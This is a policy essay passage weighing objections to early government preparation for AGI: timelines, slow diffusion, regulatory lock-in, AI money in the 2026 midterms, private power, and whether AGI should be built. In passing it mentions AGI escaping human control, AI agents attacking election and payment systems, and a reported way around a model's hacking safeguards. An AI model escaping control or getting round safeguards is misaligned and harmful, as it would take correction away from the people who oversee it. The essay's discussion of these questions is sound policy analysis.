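The institute's experts give an 80% chance that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combined with their median date, that implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has warned that, judging by recent test results, the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

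The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, closely follows the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which is a six- to eightfold increase each year. At that rate, if a system now completes 16-hour tasks half the time, its successor a year later would complete tasks of 100 to 130 hours half the time. However, these are mostly well-defined software tasks, and nobody knows how well the trend predicts performance in a ministry or a courtroom.

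The distance of AGI is enough to justify waiting only if AGI is quite unlikely to arrive in the period considered. The decision rule's invented starting numbers are a 50% chance of too little warning, a loss of 100, and 30% of that loss avertable. With these numbers, preparation that costs 2 is worthwhile if the chance of AGI in the period exceeds about 13%. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio writes that most researchers, himself included, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. That mistake is a reason not to rely heavily on a distant date, although it doesn't show that the next forecast will also be too late.

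The case that AGI is far off would be stronger if the length of tasks that AI systems can complete stopped growing for a long time. It would be much weaker if AI systems finished months-long projects in several professions without help.

### How fast its effects would spread

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who studied AI in the 2024 elections, argue that society will change slowly even if AI improves fast. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were "normal" technologies in the paper's sense even though they transformed the world. It rejects the view of AI as akin to a separate species. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the main effects to take decades, not months or years.

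An AI ability has little economic effect until companies build products around it and organisations change how they work. Suppose a new model can decide benefit claims as well as a good caseworker. An agency still has to buy it, connect it to old databases, rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and defend the results in court. A model that is twice as good may not make any of these steps twice as fast. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one of their essays with the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

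Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Thompson agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly, with American unemployment below 5%, but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" measures such as limits on what companies may release. They answered that their argument about slow diffusion was never meant to cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand an attack.

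The threats to democracy divide in a similar way. AI can replace most workers, or take over most of an agency's decisions, only as fast as employers and agencies reorganise, so citizens would have years to notice they were losing leverage. But surveillance needs only one interior ministry to adopt it, and a coup might need only a few people with exclusive access to a powerful model. Slow diffusion could even make those people more dangerous, because the courts and opposition parties would be among the late adopters.

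Ball's experience in government supports the idea that official adoption is slow. He expects it to take 15 to 20 years to connect all of the American military's equipment, even if the software succeeds, and some nuclear submarines will remain in service until the 2050s. But in his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Ball also said that all the young government staffers he knew asked AI for advice, often through personal accounts, partly because records laws could expose conversations on official ones. He knew people who had used it to draft laws and executive orders. Official figures could therefore show little AI adoption in a government whose staff already rely on it.

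Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond mainly by building resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is resilient against hackers whether or not they use AI. Governments can take such measures without predicting which model will be dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay by oliviahelens, summarises the other half of their policy argument, which is that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence that is hard to control would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. She objects that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the labour market of 2035 and still miss how deeply AI could change what it means to be human.

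In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called for "dramatic institutional change" and described resilience as the most neglected defence. They also founded a research organisation, STABL, to collect evidence on bottlenecks and on whether AI can speed up its own development. Their view of diffusion would be hard to defend if large changes in employment or public administration repeatedly followed a new AI ability within months. A long series of more capable models with little effect outside software would support it.

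### Whether anyone knows what to regulate

Ball argues for waiting because we don't yet know what future AI will be like. Present models don't easily acquire new skills after training. Developers might solve this by letting a model keep far more text in view, perhaps 50 million tokens at once, or by finding a way for it to keep changing its own parameters as it works. An inspector who tested the first kind of model in March could expect to find the same model in June. The second kind could have learned a dangerous skill in between, so a law that required only one test, before release, would suit it badly.

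Ball accepts early action where the problem is clear. Mathematicians have good reason to believe that powerful quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so governments have set new encryption standards before such computers exist. He also supports preparing for biological and cyber attacks, as well as transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which he thinks would help in almost any future.

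Ball's views on two Californian bills show how he applies this. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would originally have created a body to oversee frontier developers. Ball thought its liability rules were premature and disliked its use of a training computation threshold to decide which models it covered. He was also less sure than its supporters about the nature of the catastrophic risks. His opposition softened as legislators amended the bill. About a month after the last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Ball concluded that AI with superhuman programming and mathematical ability was near. In 2025 he supported SB 53, a narrower bill based on transparency and incident reports, although it kept the computation threshold.

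Ball therefore changed his mind fairly quickly in response to evidence. He continued to respond to evidence after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026, when he and the law scholar Kevin Frazier proposed voluntary government testing of frontier models, as a Lawfare podcast describes. But by the time he supported SB 53, a similar bill had already been through the legislature and its critics had helped improve it. If everyone had waited for o1-preview before drafting anything, California would probably have passed its law later.

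Ball's other reason for waiting is that AGI will change government itself. He sees little point in extending old institutions to govern a technology that may soon make better ones possible. When the United States was founded, its federal government had about 1,000 employees. Ball hopes a future government could again be much smaller than today's, with machines doing technical administration and politicians making the political decisions at the top.

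The objection that preparation comes too early is a weak reason to delay safeguards for democracy. A government that replaced most of its officials with AI would have few people left who could refuse an order, and citizens would have to trust machines to carry out political decisions. Whoever controls the government when new institutions are chosen will also have the most influence over the choice. Courts and legislatures that already understood AI could examine plans for this change before anyone dismissed the officials.

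Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, agrees that it is too early to write detailed rules for superintelligence, but he would begin now by helping policymakers understand AI and preparing for its effects on jobs. He expects AGI to throw politics into turmoil through lost jobs, international conflict and institutions that can't keep up. Governments would then have to make their most important decisions about superintelligence under the worst conditions.

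### How early rules can do lasting harm

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. A technology is easy to steer when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol shows how this happens. American companies began selling it in 1923. Some scientists warned about lead poisoning almost at once, but they couldn't prove that ordinary exhaust was harmful. By the 1970s the evidence was much stronger, but manufacturers had designed engines to run on the fuel and refiners had designed their plants to produce it. The United States didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

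Ball worries about the same problem with rules, because "regulation invites path dependency". Companies organise themselves around a rule, officials build careers on enforcing it, and whoever benefits from it will defend it. This can lead to lock-in, where a rule outlasts the reasons for it. He mentions American safety rules that require a person to inspect a building site even where a drone could now do the job.

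Ball's most relevant example for democracy concerns openly available models. If only a few companies can build advanced AI, one of them might become worth $50 trillion, which Ball would consider a very big problem. Open models could spread that power more widely. Strict rules that only a large company can afford to follow might eliminate open models, and so produce the concentration of power that the rule-makers feared. Ball admits that open models might turn out to be terrible, but he argues that a government that chose now might be unable to reverse its choice.

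Ball also fears that interest groups would capture a powerful AI regulator. Teachers or therapists who felt threatened by AI could press the regulator to protect their jobs, even though it was created to prevent catastrophes. Nevada and Illinois have already banned chatbots from providing therapy, which he calls "ugly interest group politics". Patients may have better reasons for wanting a human therapist than he acknowledges. Still, a law that reserves public decisions for people could protect an agency's least useful jobs as well as voters' control of government, and legislators would need to tell the two apart.

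American controls on AI chips show how a technical threshold can quickly become ineffective. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted chip but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The department dropped the data-exchange threshold a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought many such chips, and DeepSeek later used about 2,000 of a similar model, the H800, to train a leading AI system. The department could at least correct its mistake without a new law from Congress.

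Ball predicts that the computation thresholds in laws such as SB 53 will also become outdated. He would rather regulate companies based on their research spending. Companies can deduct this spending from their taxes, so they already record it carefully and don't want to understate it. Spending would still be a poor guide to danger if a small company copied a large one's model.

So far, AI rules have been easier to weaken than Ball's argument suggests. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, and Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. But in both cases powerful companies wanted weaker rules. A rule that shielded large companies from competitors might last much longer, and evidence that such rules do last would strengthen Ball's case.

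Waiting can also cause lock-in. If an agency dismisses its caseworkers while legislators wait for certainty, it will find it hard to manage without its AI system, and by then the supplier will be rich enough to lobby against limits. Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which is a reason to avoid both rigid laws and government dependence on one company's software.

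### Adding bad rules to the decision

The decision rule compares the expected benefit of preparing early with its cost. A government should also subtract from the benefit the harm it expects bad rules to do. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 2, waiting is better when the expected harm is above 1.

That harm depends on how likely the measure is to be a mistake, how much damage it would do each year, and how long it would take to correct. The following numbers are invented. Every measure has the same benefit and cost, so that only the harm differs.

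| Measure | Chance it is a mistake | Harm per year | Years until corrected | Expected harm | Benefit minus cost and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed binding rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| The same rule, expiring after two years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Duty to report incidents | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Hiring and testing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Hiring the wrong experts mostly wastes their salaries, which the cost of preparation already includes. A binding rule can do harm that appears in no government budget, for example by keeping a useful product or a small competitor out of the market. Winter and Bullock also warn that regulation tends to be harder to reverse than people expect. The objection about bad rules therefore counts much more against detailed binding duties than against hiring, reporting and testing. An expiry date limits how long a bad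 rule can last, though legislators may also let a good one lapse.

The low figure for hiring and testing holds only if nobody can use the office against political opponents. Even a small chance that the office would help someone seize power would outweigh all the other numbers in the table. Ball's fear of capture is therefore a good reason to give a new office few powers over the public and to have it supervised from outside the executive.

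A government that waits to prepare may also act more harshly later. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter placing two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export control. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Officials had reportedly heard that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. They may have been right to worry, but an established testing office might have been able to check the report first and suggest a narrower order.

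In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball says that developers depend on the few months after a model's release, before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay from such restrictions shortens that period. The week after the Commerce Department's letter, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures. He now works for a company that benefits from fewer delays, although he made his case against early rules before he took the job. His former think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, has since renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, calls superintelligence "an urgent question of national readiness".

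### Whether it is already too late

The opposite complaint is that governments have already missed their chance. Bengio says laws, regulators and treaties can take many years, if not decades, to put in place. The EU took five years and four months to go from proposing its AI Act to enforcing it against developers of general-purpose models. A law proposed in December 2026 that took as long would become enforceable in April 2032, more than three years after Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI and only six months before its forecast date for the stronger system.

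Some losses are also hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American companies' model weights. If it is, better security will protect only future models. Ball allows that the changes AI brings may be too large for any group of people to control.

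These are reasons to choose faster measures, such as a reporting duty that takes one year to adopt, over a treaty that takes ten and may come too late. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin saw signs of broad support in Congress for whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and stronger controls on chip exports. He also reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development.

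A stronger law faces the president's veto. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so overriding a veto could require about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes this obstacle in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* because he expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. Wiblin wants much stronger rules, but both writers' reasoning suggests that bills in the near future will be modest, and modest bills are also the least likely to do lasting harm if they prove mistaken.

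People who think it is too late should become more hopeful if a government obtained a company's internal records in time to prevent an incident, or made a company fix a model before releasing it. People who think there is still time should worry if companies began to ignore lawful orders, or if agencies became unable to run basic services without one supplier's AI.

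## The objection that preparation treats symptoms

A government preparing early for AGI might open a testing office, require companies to report accidents and limit its own agencies' use of AI. Some critics would object that these measures treat symptoms and leave the cause alone. They disagree about whether the cause is the poor condition of democracy, the power of the companies that develop AI, or the decision to build AGI at all, and each cause would need a different remedy.

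### Weak democracies

People who see the poor condition of democracy as the underlying problem argue that a powerful technology gives the most help to those already in a position to use it. In an unequal country whose citizens distrust their government, such people meet little resistance. Rules about AI don't change that, because the next government can repeal or ignore them. The remedy, in their view, is to reduce inequality and make government more responsive, whatever happens to AI.

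Lazar and Cuéllar identify four strains on democracy that AI agents could make worse: economic stagnation and inequality, a public sphere full of misleading content, private companies' influence over government and digital life, and leaders who dismantle checks by legal means. On the first, they argue that voters whose lives are getting worse have less to lose by choosing a leader who attacks democratic freedoms than voters whose lives are improving, who tend to avoid risks. After China joined the World Trade Organization, much American manufacturing moved there. Unemployment took over a decade to recover, and the new jobs were generally worse. Lazar and Cuéllar think the resulting disaffection, combined with cultural conflict, created a group of voters with little reason to defend the status quo. If they are right, job losses from AI could damage democracy through elections long before rulers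 stopped needing workers.

Research on inequality gives this argument some support. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) studied 23 periods of backsliding in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020. They counted a country only if its government had become much less accountable to voters and civil society, and also to bodies such as courts and the legislature. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it.

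Sweden, with a Gini coefficient of 26.4, had a predicted 4% chance of being in a period of democratic backsliding in any given year. The predicted chance was 8.4% for the United States, at 38.4, and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. In the simplest model, each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.07, so a 12-point difference slightly more than doubles them. Long experience of democracy used to protect countries against military coups, but Rau and Stokes found that even the oldest democracies were vulnerable to backsliding if they were unequal.

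The association between inequality and backsliding held in more than 100 versions of the analysis, and Rau and Stokes think it unlikely that backsliding caused the inequality. Something else could still have caused both, because their main models don't control for lasting differences between countries, which Haber and Menaldo did control for in their study of oil. Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no clear evidence across countries that inequality corrodes the quality of democracy. Inequality fell in Brazil in the 2000s without its democracy improving, and Turkey's democracy declined with no apparent change in inequality. Ansell and Samuels argue that rich people have little reason to undermine democracy, because it protects their property better than dictatorship does. Unequal democracies probably do run a higher risk of backsliding, but reducing inequality might not make them safer.

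### Private power over AI

Another argument is that a few companies decide whether to pursue AGI, how fast, and for what purposes. Regulators usually accept those choices and try to make the results safer, so companies would still make the choices even if every regulation worked. On this view, the remedy is to transfer the power to decide away from the companies.

Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. Suppose a company invites 1,000 citizens to discuss how its chatbot should answer questions about abortion, and adopts their advice. The citizens have provided an input, but they had no say in whether the company should train a more powerful model, whose data it should use, or whether it should sell to the police. The company chose the question and could have ignored the answer. Lazar and Pascal welcome such exercises but expect the public interest to conflict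 with investors' interests at many points, and they think investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company will ultimately set its agenda.

They cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as an example. The company's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A regulator could face the same problem if it had the legal power to stop a company on which the rest of the government depended.

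The amounts at stake could grow much larger. Lazar and Cuéllar note that American employers spend more than $12.5 trillion a year on wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If AI let those five companies collect the equivalent of a sixth of the wage bill, their revenue would double. Lazar and Cuéllar doubt that democracy can function with special interests that rich.

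Talk of AGI may strengthen the companies building it. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that executives who warn of a dangerous machine while racing to build it present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it. Predictions that AGI is inevitable attract investment and discourage people from asking whether anyone should build it. He thinks companies' safety teams also provide moral cover, because ordinary regulation looks trivial beside preventing human extinction. Warehouse workers whose pace is set by an algorithm and people targeted by predictive policing get less attention as a result. He would give workers a say in the software that manages them and let citizens' assemblies decide whether a city uses facial recognition.

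The European timetable fits this complaint, because the EU postponed its rules on AI in public benefits but not those on general-purpose models. But the break-ins of 2026 had shown that the danger from general-purpose models was real. O'Sullivan's account of who profits from predictions of AGI also can't show that the predictions are wrong, since a company can have a reason to exaggerate a risk that is real.

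### AI money in the midterms

The 2026 midterm elections show how people who profit from AI try to influence the rules for it. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, supported different policies. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported their results shortly after the vote.

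| Network | Backers | Policy | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and others | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

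Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. Leading the Future had far more money available than it spent. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported in February that the group claimed to have raised over $125 million.

The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where they spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, the main author of the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to oppose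 him.

The victory over Bores hurt Leading the Future in other ways. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor distanced himself from it. The network also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, usually a safe state for her party. In Florida it spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

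Individual donors spent much more. NDTV Profit puts Musk's spending at over $445 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of his money went to help Republicans in Texas, who then lost nearly all the statewide races, and that $116 million came from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. These totals overlap with the networks' money and cover causes besides AI, so adding them together would be misleading.

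Money evidently could not make AI popular, but it may be more effective at blocking laws, because a bill must pass the House and the Senate and survive a possible veto, while its opponents need to win at only one stage. A spokesman for Leading the Future made a similar point after the election when he said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Critics of private power think it matters more that both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. The networks offered voters a choice about how strictly to regulate AI companies, but not about whether those companies should be trying to build AGI.

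### The decision to build AGI

Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI. In a democracy, people are supposed to share control over decisions that transform their common life. AGI could transform it more than any earlier invention, and nobody has asked the public. They therefore call the companies' unilateral pursuit of it "self-evidently undemocratic", even if the products turn out to be safe. They want the public to decide, and the public could still choose to go ahead.

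This argument needs a reason to treat AGI differently from other inventions. Nobody voted on whether to build the printing press or the internet, and requiring prior approval for every important invention would give governments dangerous control over research. Lazar and Pascal can answer that AGI's developers have announced their goal in advance, so there is time to ask whether to build it, and that AGI might take over the work of government. They cite human cloning to show that societies can stop a technology. But cloning people promised little profit and no military advantage, so it was much easier to give up.

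It is also unclear whose permission would count. An AGI built in California would affect people in Kenya, who have no vote there. The physicist Anthony Aguirre complains in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that nearly all of humanity has been left out of the discussion.

Aguirre goes further and concludes that nobody should build AGI under present conditions. He sees four ways for the race between companies and countries to end. An agreement or outside force could stop it, one competitor could win and stop the others, the competitors could destroy one another's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. He expects all but the first to lead to war or to loss of human control. He thinks AGI might go well if many parties agreed on how to build it, kept it under control and prevented it from becoming superintelligent,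 but that no existing institution could manage this.

His forecast depends on AGI improving itself rapidly, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, but one of his arguments works without that assumption. Developers can train a model to refuse to help make a bomb, but that doesn't prevent harm from permitted uses. Companies that replace their workers with AI, or grow rich enough to influence a government, may be using their models as the developers intended.

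### The danger of an obedient AGI

Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, makes a similar argument about AGI that works exactly as intended. Many safety researchers aim for "intent-aligned" AGI, which always tries to do what its operators want. Friederich thinks such AGI would threaten liberal democracy by giving its operators enormous power, which one of them would eventually abuse.

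He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The danger from an AGI that pursues its own aims is greatest during the transition and falls to nearly nothing if developers learn to prevent it, while the danger from an obedient AGI lasts as long as the AGI exists. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophic abuse, for example, would add up to about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. Better institutions could lower the yearly risk, but they would have to keep it low under every future government.

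Friederich thinks regulating access would not be enough. Suppose a law allows only elected leaders to use AGI, for limited purposes, and makes them hand it over when they leave office. The AGI would not resist a leader who broke this law, because it does what its operator wants. Other people would have to enforce the law against someone who had the AGI's help. Several AGI operators who could check one another might protect democracy better, but Friederich doubts that such a balance would be stable. Countries can usually tell whether someone has used a nuclear weapon, but an AGI could attack in ways that are hard to detect or attribute.

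Friederich suggests an AGI that no individual operator controls, developed as an "intergenerational social project". He compares it to a constitutional court and to universities, whose own norms help them resist political control. The proposal resembles law-following AI, but the AGI would also have some goals of its own. Citizens might struggle to tell a benign independent AGI from one that had escaped control, or to change its goals by voting. Friederich calls his ideas tentative and acknowledges that it may be impossible to change AGI's character once it exists. Anyone who wants such a system would therefore need to influence its development early.

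### Public opinion and calls to slow down

Voters have become hostile to AI, but that doesn't show whether they would forbid AGI. In the NBC exit poll for the 2026 midterms, reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. A voter who worries about electricity bills and one who fears human extinction could give the same answers, and both might still want AI that cures diseases.

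Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit. These votes were the closest thing to a public decision about building AI. Unlike a company's consultation, such votes are binding, but a developer can often build in another city. They also don't limit what companies may train in the data centres that are built.

Some AI executives have also called for a slower pace. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for coordination between companies and global cooperation. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Later that month Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The executives' agreement makes a slowdown more plausible, but if companies set the pace themselves, the decision would still be private.

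### Why symptoms may still need treatment

Treating symptoms can be the right choice when the cause takes longer to remove. Clean water prevents cholera, but a city may need years to build sewers and water treatment plants. Until then, doctors can save most patients by replacing the fluid they lose, though the city still needs the sewers.

Inequality also changes slowly. If the United States lowered its Gini coefficient by half a point a year, it would take 24 years to reach Sweden's level. That would be 2050, the median date for AGI in the most cautious forecast described earlier. Even then, Rau and Stokes's model would predict a 4% annual risk of backsliding, so the country would still need safeguards.

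People who want to stop AGI need much of the institutional capacity that they may dismiss as treating symptoms. Friederich identifies three problems with a ban: deciding which AI research it covers, enforcing it without intolerable intrusion, and dealing with developers abroad. To address these, governments would need people who can judge how general a model is, legal powers to inspect data centres, and ways to find out what other countries are building. Aguirre accepts that stopping the race peacefully would take government intervention at home or unprecedented coordination between countries. Antitrust officials trying to break up an AI company would also need to understand its business.

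Some kinds of preparation, however, help more than others. A register of large computing centres would be useful for both ordinary regulation and a ban, while an office that only collects accident reports would learn little about a secret training run. People who hope for a ban therefore have good reason to care which of these a government builds first.

Some of the threats would also arise in a healthy democracy. Lazar and Cuéllar describe AI agents attacking payment systems, private messaging, broadcasters and the equipment that runs elections. A country with little inequality and a trusted parliament depends on such systems too. Citizens who trust their agencies might let them hand more decisions to AI, and sooner.

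The three cures would affect the five threats unequally. These are rough judgements, based on how each threat works.

| Threat | Stronger democracy | Less private power over AI | No AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation of public decisions | Mixed, because trusted agencies may delegate more | Limits developers' influence, but officials still want to save time | Slows it, though weaker systems already influence decisions |
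| Loss of citizens' leverage | Helps people secure rights while they can still bargain | Could spread the wealth from automation | Prevents most of it |
| Mass surveillance | Courts and journalists can resist it | Little effect when the state runs the system | Little effect, because existing AI can do much of it |
| AI-enabled coup | More people would refuse to help, if the plotters needed people | Obstructs a company's leader more than a president | Removes the most powerful tools |
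| Control of information | Gives people better sources to compare | Large effect on platforms and chatbots | Little effect, because current chatbots already persuade |

### Where the objection still holds

Preparation does harm when it replaces reform. Legislators have limited time, and an AI testing office is much easier to approve than a tax that reduces inequality or a law that limits political donations. Suppose a government opens the office, announces that it has dealt with AI, and drops a bill that would let people appeal automated benefit decisions. Even if the office works well, people who wrongly lose their benefits are worse off than if the government had passed the bill instead.

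Official testing can also make a project seem legitimate even when officials have no power to block it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can test a model but not delay its release. The developer can then truthfully tell customers that government experts examined the model, and many will assume that the experts approved it. An institute could reduce this risk by publishing what it was not allowed to test and stating that it could not block the release, but the public would gain control only if officials had the power to refuse.

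The objection is harder to answer when preparation assumes that AGI will arrive. Winter and Bullock want governments to keep their options open, but the option of not building AGI becomes less practical as companies invest more, rivals catch up and agencies come to depend on AI. A government that spends ten years building capacity while development continues may end up well prepared to regulate AGI but unable to prevent it, having in effect chosen to allow AGI without consulting the public.

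A legislature could prevent this by setting a point beyond which companies need its permission to continue. For example, it could forbid them to train systems that can do most AI research without human help until it had held public hearings and voted to allow it. Officials would need to recognise when a company was approaching that point, using the testing and inspection systems that governments are starting to build. A vote in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, and rich donors could still influence the legislators. But voters could remove legislators who decided badly, which they cannot do to a company's directors.
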